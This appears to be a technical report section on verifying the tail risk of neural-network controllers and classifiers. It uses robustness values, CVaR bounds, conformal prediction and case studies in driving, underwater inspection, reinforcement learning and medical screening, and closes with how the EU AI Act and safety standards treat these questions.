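An assessor can sometimes avoid assuming a complete distribution by combining a worst-case proof with sampling. If a verifier proves that a network never fails within a region, the failure probability is at most the probability that an input falls outside it. If three million independent real inputs all fell inside the region, the rule of three would support a bound of one in a million at 95% confidence. These inputs would not need labels, because checking whether an input is inside the region doesn't require knowing the right answer.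 This approach is practical for a controller with five sensor readings, whose normal ranges engineers can write down. It is much harder for a camera, because no one has a mathematical description of all the images that show a pedestrian.

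## What changes when the network's outputs control a system?

A classifier in a car is part of a closed loop. Other software turns its decisions into steering and braking, and the camera's next image depends on where the car goes. An error can affect later inputs as well as the current decision, so the classifier should be judged by the outcome of the whole journey. Kishida's certificate and the proofs about ACAS Xu networks each cover a single pass through a network, not the movements that follow.

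### From frames to journeys

A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, and a classifier with 99.9% accuracy gets about 36 of them wrong. Missing a pedestrian in one frame may hardly affect the car's motion if the classifier detects them a tenth of a second later, but if it misses them in ten frames in a row, a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres before it begins to brake.

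Accuracy doesn't determine how often ten errors occur in a row. Let q be the chance that the frame after an error is also misclassified. A run of errors then lasts 1/(1 − q) frames on average and reaches ten frames with probability q⁹. In the table, the total stays at 36 errors an hour and only q changes.

| Chance that the frame after an error is also wrong | Separate runs of errors per hour | Runs of ten or more errors |
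|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (errors are independent) | 36 | One in 3 × 10²⁵ hours |
| 50% | 18 | One in 28 hours |
| 90% | 3.6 | One in 43 minutes |

Neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so q is probably much higher than 0.1%. Errors also cluster because they depend on what the system is doing. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of camera images that blur at high speed and reflections that distort LiDAR readings (distances measured with laser beams) at particular angles. Such errors can last as long as the car keeps the same speed or angle.

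A common defence is to act on the majority decision over the last five frames. This removes isolated errors but does little about ten errors in a row, and it delays the response to a real pedestrian by two frames.

The controller also influences which images the classifier receives. Suppose a lane-keeping network is accurate near the middle of the lane and poor near the edge. If the test images come from a careful human driver, nearly all show the middle. When the network itself drives, a small error moves the car towards the edge, where the network makes more errors and may drift further. The next few decisions may also be correct and bring the car back before any harm is done. A test on a fixed set of images shows neither effect. Replacing the network can change the distribution of inputs even if the roads and weather stay the same.

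### Scoring a whole trajectory

Assessing a closed-loop system therefore requires a score for its trajectory, the sequence of states it passes through from start to finish. The robustness value is one such score. If the requirement is to stay at least 20 cm from a wall, the robustness value is the smallest distance to the wall during the run, minus 20 cm. A car whose closest distance to the wall is 50 cm has a robustness value of 30 cm, and one whose closest distance is 10 cm has a value of −10 cm.

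The robustness value is also a tolerance. If a run has a value of 0.3 metres, every other run that stays less than 0.3 metres from that run at each moment also meets the requirement.

Many requirements involve timing, and engineers often write these in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language whose operators, such as "always", "eventually" and "until", can each have a time window. Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, use the example of a delivery robot. The robot must stay out of two areas for the first three units of time, reach region A between times 1 and 2, and reach region B within one unit after that. Of the six paths they draw, one violates the specification, one barely satisfies it and four satisfy it comfortably. A pass-or-fail check would not distinguish the path that barely satisfies the specification from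 the four that satisfy it comfortably.

To compute the robustness value of an STL specification, software first finds the margin by which each simple condition holds at each moment. "And" and "always" then take the lowest of these values, while "or" and "eventually" take the highest. Suppose an underwater vehicle must never stay more than 30 metres from a pipeline for longer than ten seconds at a stretch. It drifts out to 34 metres, but every ten-second window includes a moment when it is within 28 metres. "Eventually" takes the highest value in each window, so the robustness value is at least 2 metres. Under the simpler rule "always stay within 30 metres", it would be −4 metres. The robustness value can understate how far a trajectory is from a violation but never overstates it.

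### The tail over trajectories

Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, combine robustness values with tail measures:

1. Run the whole system many times, with random starting positions and random noise.
2. Compute the robustness value of each run, and use its negative as the loss, so that a positive loss is a violation.
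3. Calculate an upper bound on the VaR or CVaR of this loss that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%.
4. Repeat this for each candidate controller and prefer the one with the lowest bound.

The method treats the network as a black box, so its size doesn't matter. The runs must be independent, but the frames within a run need not be, so clustered errors aren't a problem.

The bound on VaR allows for sampling error by moving further into the tail. With 50,000 runs, α = 0.1 and 95% confidence, it is the loss that about 8.4% of the runs exceed, instead of 10%. The bound on CVaR requires a maximum possible loss, like the bound of Akella and colleagues. It assumes that a small extra fraction of outcomes have this maximum loss:

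extra fraction = √(ln(1/δ) / (2N))

Here N is the number of runs and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 50,000 runs and δ = 0.05, the extra outcomes fill 5.5% of the tail at α = 0.1. With 300 runs, they fill 71% of it, so the bound depends mostly on the assumed maximum.

The printed CVaR bound needs care because its risk-level symbol has a different meaning in the paper's definition of CVaR. Cleaveland and colleagues set the risk level at 0.9, which under their definition means the worst 10%. In the bound, the same symbol has to be the size of the tail, so entering 0.9 would give a bound for the worst 90%.

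### A racing car with three versions of its sensor

Cleaveland and colleagues tested six networks that steer a one-tenth-scale racing car around a right-angled hallway corner. The networks receive 21 LiDAR distances and output steering commands instead of classes, but the method is the same. All six learned to drive in a simulator with an idealised LiDAR.

Real laser beams can bounce off shiny surfaces and return distances that are far too long. To imitate this, Cleaveland and colleagues built a second simulator in which five of the 21 beams, chosen at random, fail for the whole run. In a third, a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained to imitate real LiDAR recordings produces the readings. They ran each controller 50,000 times in each simulator. The table shows the bounds on CVaR at α = 0.1, in metres. A positive number means that the worst tenth of runs violate the distance requirement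 on average.

| Controller | Idealised LiDAR | Failed beams | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.080 | 0.152 | 0.167 |
| 2 | −0.044 | 0.126 | 0.121 |
| 3 | −0.030 | 0.201 | 0.184 |
| 4 | −0.079 | 0.106 | 0.152 |
| 5 | −0.056 | 0.095 | 0.106 |
| 6 | −0.044 | 0.078 | 0.103 |

Every controller looks safe with the idealised LiDAR simulator and unsafe with the failed-beam simulator and the GAN. The idealised simulator is also no help in choosing between controllers. Controller 1 has the lowest risk there but the second highest with the GAN. The rank correlation between the idealised and GAN risks is −0.09, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The correlation between the failed-beam and GAN risks is 0.94.

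Cleaveland and colleagues suggest that the controller with the lowest risk in the model is likely to do best on the real system, and say that their experiments confirm this, but the idealised column is a clear counterexample. A more defensible conclusion is that a simulator can rank controllers if it includes the kind of fault that will impair them.

In one case, CVaR gave better guidance than VaR. In the failed-beam simulator, controller 4 had the lowest VaR, at 0.026 compared with 0.030 for controller 6, but its CVaR was higher than controller 6's. With the GAN, controller 6 did better on both measures, and its VaR was about half of controller 4's. An assessor who relied on VaR from the failed-beam simulator would have wrongly picked controller 4 over controller 6.

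It is harder to judge how close the GAN comes to reality. Cleaveland and colleagues fed real LiDAR recordings to each controller and compared its steering commands with those it gave in each simulator. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets of commands was 0.9 to 2.4 for the GAN, 2.0 to 7.6 for the idealised LiDAR and 2.0 to 7.9 for failed beams. The GAN was the closest for all six controllers, but controller 5's commands were still distributed visibly differently with the GAN than with real data. The comparison covered only the first three seconds of each run, on the straight part of the hallway, and left out the corner, where a car is most likely to crash. The experiments did not measure the tail risk of the physical car.

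### An underwater vehicle

The other test involves a vehicle that follows a pipeline on the seabed and inspects it by sonar. The vehicle must stay within a set range of distances from the pipeline and, if it leaves that range, return within a set time. Cleaveland and colleagues trained four controllers in a fast, simplified simulator, each with a different "safety range" in the reward. They then ran each controller 5,000 times in that simulator and 300 times in a slower, more detailed physics simulator, which stood in for the real vehicle.

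| Safety range in training | VaR, simplified | VaR, detailed | CVaR, simplified | CVaR, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10.1 | −7.9 | −7.0 | −4.4 |
| 15 | −1.9 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 13.1 |
| 30 | −8.3 | −6.0 | −5.3 | 8.8 |
| 50 | −10.1 | −8.4 | −7.4 | −5.5 |

This time the simplified simulator ranked the four controllers correctly by CVaR, but it did not predict how much worse each would get in the detailed simulator. CVaR rose by about 2 for the controller with a safety range of 50 and by 14 for the one with a range of 30, which went from apparently safe to clearly unsafe. VaR at α = 0.1 did not reveal that failure even in the detailed simulator.

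The numbers for the detailed simulator are better treated as estimates than as guaranteed bounds. With 300 runs, the VaR formula requires the loss at the 106th percentile, which doesn't exist. An exact binomial calculation would have given a valid bound, at around the 21st-highest of the 300 losses.

### How much can risk rise outside the simulator?

Cleaveland and colleagues also prove a limit on the increase in risk from one system to another. Suppose that the simulated and real systems, given the same starting position and the same random disturbances, never end up more than a distance Δ apart. The robustness value is itself a distance, so it can fall by at most Δ in any run, and the loss can rise by at most Δ. Adding Δ to every loss adds Δ to the risk. Therefore

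risk of the real system ≤ risk in the simulator + Δ

This holds for the mean, VaR and CVaR. Conversely, if one controller's risk in the simulator is at least 2Δ lower than another's, its risk in reality is no higher than the other's.

It is hard to find a small enough Δ. One approach multiplies limits on how much each part of the loop can amplify a difference. Suppose these limits allow a difference to grow by 10% at each step, and each step adds up to 1 mm of new error. After 100 steps, which is ten seconds at ten steps a second, Δ is 138 metres. If the system instead shrinks any difference by 10% at each step, Δ never exceeds 1 cm. Control theorists call a system that shrinks differences in this way "incrementally input-to-state stable", but proving this property for a neural network controller is difficult.

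The alternative is to measure the differences, which Cleaveland and colleagues did by running the failed-beam and GAN simulators 5,000 times in pairs from the same starting positions. The limit is then the CVaR in the failed-beam simulator plus the CVaR of the difference, which varies from run to run. For the six controllers, the limits were between 1.6 and 2.5 metres, while the CVaRs with the GAN were between 0.10 and 0.18 metres. The limits were therefore 11 to 21 times too high, though Cleaveland and colleagues describe them as "a bit larger". Controllers 5 and 6 had both the lowest limits and the lowest actual risks, which is some evidence that the limits are useful for ranking. But the guarantee about ranking doesn't apply, because the controllers' risks in the failed-beam simulator differ by at most 0.12 metres, far less than 2Δ, which is more than 5 metres.

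For the underwater vehicle, the upper bounds on CVaR for the four controllers ranged from 13 to 43. Because all four bounds were positive, they could not show that any controller was safe, even though two of the controllers had a negative CVaR in the detailed simulator.

Cleaveland and colleagues apply the same addition to VaR, but their theorem requires subadditivity, which VaR lacks. A valid version splits the tail level between the two terms. For example, the second system's VaR at α = 0.1 is at most the first system's VaR at α = 0.05 plus the VaR of the difference at α = 0.05.

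Measuring the difference also requires running the second system, and an assessor who has those runs can compute that system's risk directly, as Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge. The runs are also hard to pair outside simulation. Two simulators can use the same random numbers, but nobody can replay the same gust of wind for a real car.

### Is a failure probability only an average?

An older approach, statistical model checking, also runs a system many times and uses the results to bound the probability that the system violates its specification. Cleaveland and colleagues argue that users of this method can "fall into the trap of only looking at the average performance", while safety may depend on the tail.

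This is mostly unfair. The share of runs that fail is an average only in the sense that it is the mean of a 0-or-1 loss. It doesn't measure how a typical run performs, and a low limit on it restricts how often rare failures can occur. Such a limit is also equivalent to a limit on VaR, one of the tail measures that Cleaveland and colleagues propose. A system violates its specification in at most 10% of runs exactly when the VaR of its negated robustness value is at most zero at α = 0.1. Their survey of statistical model checking also includes work on rare events.

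The criticism is right that a failure probability doesn't measure severity. A car that brushes the wall counts the same as one that hits it at speed, and a narrow success counts the same as a comfortable one. Robustness values reflect these differences, and CVaR averages those values over the worst runs.

The underwater controller with a safety range of 30 had a positive CVaR in the detailed simulator. If that number is an estimate from the 300 runs, at least one run violated the specification. Even a single failure in 300 runs gives a 95% upper bound of 1.6% on the failure probability. An assessor who used statistical model checking and required a failure probability of at most 1% would therefore have rejected this controller, although it would have passed an assessment using VaR at α = 0.1. CVaR also shows that the worst tenth of runs missed the requirement by a large distance on average.

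### Can training repair the tail?

In an October 2026 preprint on safe reinforcement learning, Tetteh and Fleming ask whether developers can correct high tail risk once they have measured it. Safe reinforcement learning trains a controller to maximize reward while keeping its safety costs within a limit. Most methods apply the limit to the average cost per episode.

In the navigation tasks, a simulated robot has to reach goals among hazards. Each episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and has a cost budget of 25, and every violation adds to the cost. Tetteh and Fleming evaluated five standard training methods on three of these tasks, though not every method on every task. The results for the easiest task include all five. In those results, "return" is the total reward and "tail cost" is the average cost over the worst tenth of episodes.

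| Training method | Return | Mean cost | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |

The tail cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget across all nine combinations of method and task. The mean cost also exceeded the budget in eight of them, so the mean was enough to show that those controllers were unsafe. The exception, CPO on the easiest task, is the only case here that fits the paper's title. It has the lowest mean cost in the table but the second-highest tail cost, and it achieves little of the task.

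Two more cases appear in a later comparison, on a task that involves pushing an object. Their mean costs were 20 and 8 and their tail costs 204 and 76, with returns close to zero. The tail costs are about ten times the means, the highest ratio possible at α = 0.1 when costs are never negative, so nearly all the cost came from the worst tenth. (Tetteh and Fleming report one ratio as 10.2, which must be due to rounding.)

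By the same limit, any controller with a mean cost of at most 2.5 has a tail cost of at most 25, so lowering the mean is a simple way to control the tail. Tetteh and Fleming trained two standard methods with average-cost targets of 10 and 5 instead of 25, on two tasks in which a simulated animal or robot runs under a speed limit. SAC-Lagrangian produced a controller with a safe tail on both tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian did so on one. Each result comes from a single training run, but they show that a stricter limit on the mean can sometimes make the tail safe without a tail constraint.

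Stricter constraints did not help on navigation. Tetteh and Fleming tried four approaches over 38 training runs, including two that used CVaR during training. As the penalties increased, the return fell towards zero, but the tail cost stayed far above the budget.

They also built a controller, OQ-SAC, which estimates the distribution of future costs and penalises its upper tail. On three of four running tasks, its tail cost stayed within the budget in every training run. On the fourth, one of five runs exceeded the budget, with a tail cost of 28.3, while SAC-Lagrangian was safe in all three of its runs. No method kept its tail cost within budget on any of the four navigation tasks. In separate tests on two running tasks, OQ-SAC remained safe when either the tail penalty or the exploration rule was removed, so the tail penalty was not essential there.

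Tetteh and Fleming think that the tail is controllable when safe episodes with a high return are common. All 200 episodes on one running task were within budget and earned a high return. On a button-pressing navigation task, only 7% of episodes were within budget. Their explanation is plausible, but all the successes are running tasks and all the failures are navigation tasks, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible.

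CVaR can show how severe failures are, which a failure rate does not measure. In a small experiment that varied the number of hazards, 90% of episodes with one hazard were within budget, and the tail cost was 41. With two hazards, 94% were within budget, but the tail cost was 116, and the six episodes over budget must have cost between 177 and 194 on average. The controller with two hazards was therefore better by the share of safe episodes, although its worst episodes were far worse.

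The evidence is thin because the samples are small. Most results come from three training runs, and even if all three are safe, the training method could still produce an unsafe controller up to 63% of the time, at 95% confidence. Each tail cost is the average of ten episodes out of 100, and a type of disaster that occurs in 1% of episodes has a 37% chance of not occurring in 100. The large violations in navigation are far too consistent to be explained by small samples, but the safe tails in the running tasks are less certain.

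### Simulating rare crashes

Even 50,000 episodes are too few to estimate the crash rate of a good driver. In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often a complete driving system would crash on a simulated highway.

In a closed loop, the random input is everything that varies during a journey, such as the starting positions and each surrounding driver's behaviour at every moment. If ten other cars each make ten decisions a second, a ten-second scene contains 1,000 random choices. With that many choices, importance sampling is as unreliable as it is for images, unless the proposal changes only a few of them. The negative of the robustness value is a natural score for multilevel splitting.

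With either method, the estimate can be badly wrong if real drivers brake later or change lanes more abruptly than the simulated ones. An assessor also has to decide whether the simulated camera images are realistic enough to cause the same errors as real ones.

### Bounding the errors of a camera

Geng and colleagues avoid simulating images in the proof itself. They assume that engineers know the vehicle's laws of motion and the rule its controller follows. The unknown part is a perception network that estimates the vehicle's position from an image. A statistical method bounds the error of this estimate, and a worst-case calculation then finds everywhere the vehicle could go if the error stays within the bound.

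The statistical part is conformal prediction, which uses the largest perception error from each of N calibration runs. If a new run comes from the same distribution, its largest error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all N + 1. With 99 calibration runs, the new error has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th-smallest calibration error. That calibration error is essentially an estimate of VaR at α = 0.05, with a small correction for sample size. The guarantee does not depend on the shape of the distribution.

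Using one number per run handles clustered errors, because the bound holds however the frames within a run depend on each other. The alternative is to bound the error separately at each of, say, 90 time steps and divide the allowed 5% failure rate among them. Each step's bound could then fail at most 0.056% of the time, which requires about 1,800 calibration runs and produces much looser bounds.

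Geng and colleagues improve on a single bound by dividing the possible states into regions, each with its own bound and its own share of the 5%. Large errors on one part of a track therefore do not raise the bounds elsewhere. The second part, reachability analysis, starts from all permitted starting positions and computes, for each step, a set containing every state the system could be in. If these sets never overlap with the unsafe states, at least 95% of runs are safe.

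They tested this on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimates the car's position from blurred images. They used 2,000 simulated runs to choose the regions and calculate the bounds, and another 2,000 to test them.

| Method | Total size of the reachable sets | Test runs within the error bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
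| Two regions | 9.85 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| Four regions | 5.27 | 95.4% | 107 hours |
| Seven regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Bounds that vary with time, best version | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |

Smaller sets are better because imprecision is less likely to make them overlap with unsafe states. Using seven regions reduced the total size by 21% compared with an earlier method whose bounds vary with time, but took about five times as long to compute. Using two regions did much worse than the earlier method.

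Geng and colleagues describe the blur as a distribution shift, which it is for the perception network, because the network learned from clear images. But the calibration and test runs had the same blur, so there was no shift for the error bounds. The 95% guarantee requires new runs to come from the same distribution as the calibration runs, so the experiment does not show what would happen if the blur became worse after calibration.

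As with other failure probabilities, an assessor can allow for a limited shift by multiplying the 5% by the largest factor by which any kind of run could be more common in use than in calibration. If that factor is 20, the limit rises to 100% and the guarantee is useless.

Even without a distribution shift, one unsafe run in 20 is far too many for most safety-critical systems. Conformal prediction can give stricter bounds, but a bound that fails in at most one run in a million needs at least 999,999 calibration runs. Engineers may be able to prove safety with fewer runs by using reachability analysis, if they can justify a hard limit on the perception error in some other way.

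### Testing the model in a new environment

Instead of assuming that the environment stays the same, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, measure whether it has changed. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the possible states into small tiles. In each tile, count how often the vision system's estimate is wrong by different amounts, and turn each frequency into a range of plausible probabilities.
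2. Use a program called a model checker to find the lowest probability of success that any combination of probabilities within these ranges would allow.
3. Collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely it is that the true probabilities there also fall within the ranges.

The ranges form an ambiguity set, and the second step computes the worst case over it. The result is a probability about a success rate, for example a 70% chance that the system succeeds in at least 58% of runs in the new environment.

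In one test, an agent had to reach a target without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the target's position. The model checker guaranteed a success rate of at least 58%. In four more datasets from the original environment, every run succeeded, and the method gave a confidence of 65% to 78% that the ranges still applied. Peper and colleagues also added a constant error to the estimates in ten other environments. Success rates were between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the confidence was zero in all ten.

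The method therefore gave a clear warning whenever the system had become much worse. We don't know how well the method detects moderate changes, because Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts that they could not conclusively classify. An assessor would most need help with moderate changes, since a few dozen runs would clearly show a fall in the success rate from 100% to 50%.

The guarantees also depend heavily on the tiles. In one comparison, halving their width raised the proven success rate from 3.6% to 99.98%, with no change in the system. The model checker guaranteed a 99.9% success rate on Mountain Car, but the starting states this covered had the car already near the top at almost full speed, three or four steps from the goal.

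Peper and colleagues calculate the confidence separately for each tile and report the median, because tiles with little data would otherwise lower the result. However, the median can stay high while the ranges are wrong in nearly half the tiles, and those could be the tiles where the system is most likely to crash. Their theorem is stated for their most conservative method, so its guarantee does not cover the reported medians.

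The model also assumes that the environment's random effects are drawn independently at each step, so it can't represent dirt on the lens that distorts every image for a whole journey. Under this assumption, a vision system that makes a serious error in at most 1% of frames in every tile would have a probability of at most 10⁻²⁰ of making ten in a row. If the 1% comes from a lens that is dirty on one journey in 100, the true probability is about 1% per journey. Geng and colleagues' calibration runs would include such journeys if the lens gets dirty as often during calibration as in use.

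## How should tail results bear on the decision to deploy?

A tail result can support a decision only if someone has said beforehand what result would be good enough. An assessor therefore has to fix five things before the test. Suppose a classifier sorts chest X-rays by urgency, so that doctors read the suspected cancers first:

1. **The harm and its loss scale.** The loss is the number of days by which an error delays a patient's treatment.
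2. **The operating conditions.** The patients are adults at three named hospitals, X-rayed on the scanners in use there now.
3. **The tail level.** α is 5%.
4. **The acceptable value.** CVaR must be at most five days.
5. **The confidence.** The assessor must be able to show this with 95% confidence.

Together these amount to the claim that the worst-served 5% of patients at these hospitals wait at most five extra days on average. A doctor might object that one patient waiting ten extra days is much worse than ten patients each waiting one. If so, the loss scale needs to change before the test starts.

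The classifier meets the requirement if the upper confidence bound on CVaR is below the five-day limit, and fails if the lower bound is above it. If the limit lies between the two bounds, the test is inconclusive. The assessor can then collect more data or restrict the operating conditions, but should not count the result as a pass.

The limit of five days also needs a justification, and the best one is usually a comparison with current practice. If doctors now read X-rays in order of arrival, the assessor can measure the delays this causes for the same patients. If the worst-served 5% already wait eight extra days, a classifier with a CVaR of five days is an improvement, and refusing it would leave patients worse off. The mean still matters, because a classifier could improve the tail by slightly delaying everyone else.

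### Choosing the tail level

Suppose two classifiers, G and H, sort the same 1,000 X-rays. G delays one patient by 50 days, nine by 5 days and 200 by one day. H delays one patient by 40 days, nine by 20 days and nobody else.

| Tail level α | Patients in the tail | CVaR of G, in days | CVaR of H, in days | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the mean) | 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.22 | H |
| 20% | 200 | 1.4 | 1.1 | H |
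| 5% | 50 | 2.7 | 4.4 | G |
| 1% | 10 | 9.5 | 22 | G |
| 0.1% | 1 | 50 | 40 | H |

The ranking reverses twice, at α values of about 13.5% and 0.17%. Lowering α therefore does more than make the same test stricter, and a developer who could choose α after seeing the results could make either classifier win.

Both measured values at α = 5% are below the five-day limit, but neither classifier passes because the upper bounds on CVaR are well above it. If no delay can exceed 60 days, the bound that Cleaveland and colleagues used for their racing cars gives about 48 days for G and 51 for H. A sharper bound might be lower, but the tail contains only 50 patients.

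There are two good grounds for choosing α. The first is how far conditions could change, because CVaR at α covers cases becoming up to 1/α times as common as in the test. This is a factual question for people who know the hospitals. The second is the size of the smallest group that should have its own guarantee. This is an ethical question and should be decided by someone who answers to the patients, such as a regulator or a hospital's safety board. The developer should supply evidence on the first question but decide neither, because it gains from a lenient answer.

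A shortage of test data is a bad reason to pick a larger α, because it limits what the assessor can claim but doesn't make the smaller group less important. Li and colleagues' α* removes the need to fix α in advance, but someone still has to choose the acceptable loss and decide whether the resulting α* is small enough.

### Setting a threshold by tail cost

A developer can also use CVaR to set the threshold above which a finished medical classifier flags a patient. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) compares three ways of setting this threshold.

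Let K be the cost of a false alarm and L the cost of a missed case. If a patient has the disease with probability p, flagging them has an expected cost of (1 − p)K, and not flagging them has an expected cost of pL. Flagging is cheaper when

p > K/(K + L)

The three rules differ only in the losses they use in this formula. Maximising accuracy gives both errors the same loss, so it flags patients with p above 1/2. Minimising expected loss uses each error's average loss over all scenarios. Minimising CVaR uses each error's average loss within the worst fraction α of scenarios. Which scenarios are worst can depend on the threshold, so the calculation has to find the threshold and the worst scenarios together.

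The scores in their model are ranks between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.9 flags the top 10% of patients. To turn a probability into a threshold, Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki assume an S-shaped relationship between the two. Let r be the share of patients with the disease, k a number that is higher for better classifiers, and p* the value of K/(K + L) in the tail. When r is below one half and p* is at most r, the thresholds are

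accuracy: 1 − r × sin(k/(2(1 − r))) / sin k

CVaR: (1 − r) + ((1 − r)/k) × arcsin((p*/r − 1) × sin k)

With r = 0.15, k = 1.549 and p* = 0.022, these are 0.88 and 0.29. The first flags 12% of patients and the second 71%.

Those numbers come from a mammography case study that covers screening women without symptoms (50,000 examinations a year, 0.8% with cancer) and diagnosing suspected cases (6,000 a year, 15% with cancer). Follow-up care for a false alarm costs $1,191 in screening and $2,516 in diagnosis. A missed cancer leads to a paid malpractice claim 2% of the time, at a base cost of $250,000 or $500,000. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki vary the costs over 1,000 scenarios and take CVaR at α = 0.05. The accuracy column below is derived from their other figures.

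| Setting | Threshold minimises | Examinations flagged | Cancers found | Accuracy | CVaR above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Errors | 0.01% | 1% | 99.2% | 77% |
| Screening | Expected loss | 0.8% | 16% | 98.7% | 51% |
| Screening | CVaR | 15.9% | 67% | 84% | 0% |
| Diagnosis | Errors | 11.9% | 61% | 91% | 297% |
| Diagnosis | Expected loss | 36.8% | 86% | 74% | 74% |
| Diagnosis | CVaR | 71.0% | 98% | 44% | 0% |

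Accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a cancer screening threshold. The most accurate threshold misses 99% of cancers, because a program that cleared every woman would be right 99.2% of the time.

The case against expected loss is much weaker. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki advise providers to prefer tail risk to expected loss when errors have unequal costs and can lead to liability. In screening, the CVaR threshold does reduce the average loss in the worst 5% of scenarios, from about $33 million a year to $22 million. But by my reading of the same figures it

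 raises the mean annual loss from about $4.5 million to $10.9 million. If one year in 20 is a bad one, the firm pays about $128 million more over 20 years to save about $11 million in the bad year. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki acknowledge that an insurer who imposed the CVaR threshold on such a firm would leave it worse off, even after counting the other benefits of insurance.

For patients, the CVaR threshold may still be the better one. It finds about 205 more cancers a year but raises about 7,300 more false alarms. The loss barely reflects this benefit, because 98% of missed cancers cost the firm nothing. If every missed cancer counted as $250,000, minimising the mean loss would flag anyone with a probability above about 0.5%, a lower threshold than CVaR's 1.2%. CVaR partly compensates for a loss scale that undervalues missed cancers. The expected-cost objection applies here, because it would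 be better to correct the scale.

The tail in this study also differs from the others because only the costs vary between scenarios. The classifier's error rates are the same in all of them, so the CVaR doesn't show whether it performs worse for some groups of patients or when the inputs change. If every scenario has the same ratio of K to L, α doesn't affect the threshold. Otherwise, narrowing the tail can raise or lower it. In one of the study's examples, as the tail narrows, a hospital might first raise its threshold to save scarce supplies, then lower it sharply once the tail contains only epidemics, when missed cases spread disease.

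The case study uses no actual classifier or claims against one. The published ranges come from redrawing the random cost scenarios, so they don't account for uncertainty in inputs such as the 2% claim rate.

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki suggest that insurers could make the CVaR threshold a condition of cover. The insurer would check decision logs and refuse claims arising from decisions made at any other threshold. This would give a say over α to a party that loses money from bad tail outcomes, although the insurer's loss is the amount it pays out rather than the harm to patients.

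### What laws and standards require

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act places its main safety duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and requires providers to declare the accuracy and the metrics used. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets the robustness and cybersecurity requirements as resilience against disruptions to performance. It also aims to inform the benchmarks and measurement methods that Article 15 calls for. Fraunhofer FOKUS's compliance checklist, *Article 15*, includes documented error rates and limits, and robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions.

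The Act addresses severity through Article 9, on risk management, which requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. The provider chooses both, so the Act requires a decision like the one about the X-ray classifier but does not set any of the numbers.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026, mainly because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products and their safety components. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

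The Act directly covers medical devices, among other products, but not cars or aircraft, so Article 15 doesn't apply directly to a car's pedestrian classifier. The 2026 regulation also ended the Act's direct coverage of machinery. For aviation, under the regulation, lawmakers must instead take the high-risk requirements into account when they write rules on AI safety components.

Two voluntary standards are important for vehicles. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as when a camera cannot distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. Under it, developers set a criterion for acceptable risk, derive a test target from it, and search for unknown hazardous scenarios. UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an autonomous vehicle is acceptably safe where it will operate. It leaves the developer to choose and defend the numerical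 targets.

EASA, the European aviation regulator, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), they cover systems that assist people or work alongside them, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to each part of aviation. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base this work on the second issue of the agency's guidance on machine learning. In that guidance, EASA asks applicants for a safety assessment, quantified bounds on how well a model generalises to new data, and robustness tests in adverse conditions. A proposed third issue also covers what it calls "advanced automation", where the human user may not be present.

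| Document | Average accuracy | Failure rate | Severity | Rare conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider declares it and chooses the metric | No fixed rate; provider sets thresholds | Yes, in risk management | Resilience to errors and faults |
| ISO 21448 | Not sufficient | Developer derives a target from the accepted risk | Yes | Yes, including unknown scenarios |
| UL 4600 | Not sufficient | Developer sets and defends it | Yes, in the safety case | Yes |
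| EASA guidance | Performance metrics, with bounds on generalisation | Through the safety assessment | Yes, through the safety assessment | Robustness in adverse conditions |

None of the four prescribes CVaR or a tail level. An assessor can use a tail measure as evidence under any of them, but can't cite any of them to justify α = 5%.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an American research agenda with no legal force, comes closest to a distributionally robust requirement. It criticises machine learning research for usually evaluating models on accuracy alone. It proposes test datasets that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. Developers would have to keep risk, defined as harm multiplied by probability, below a stated tolerance for every distribution in a range.

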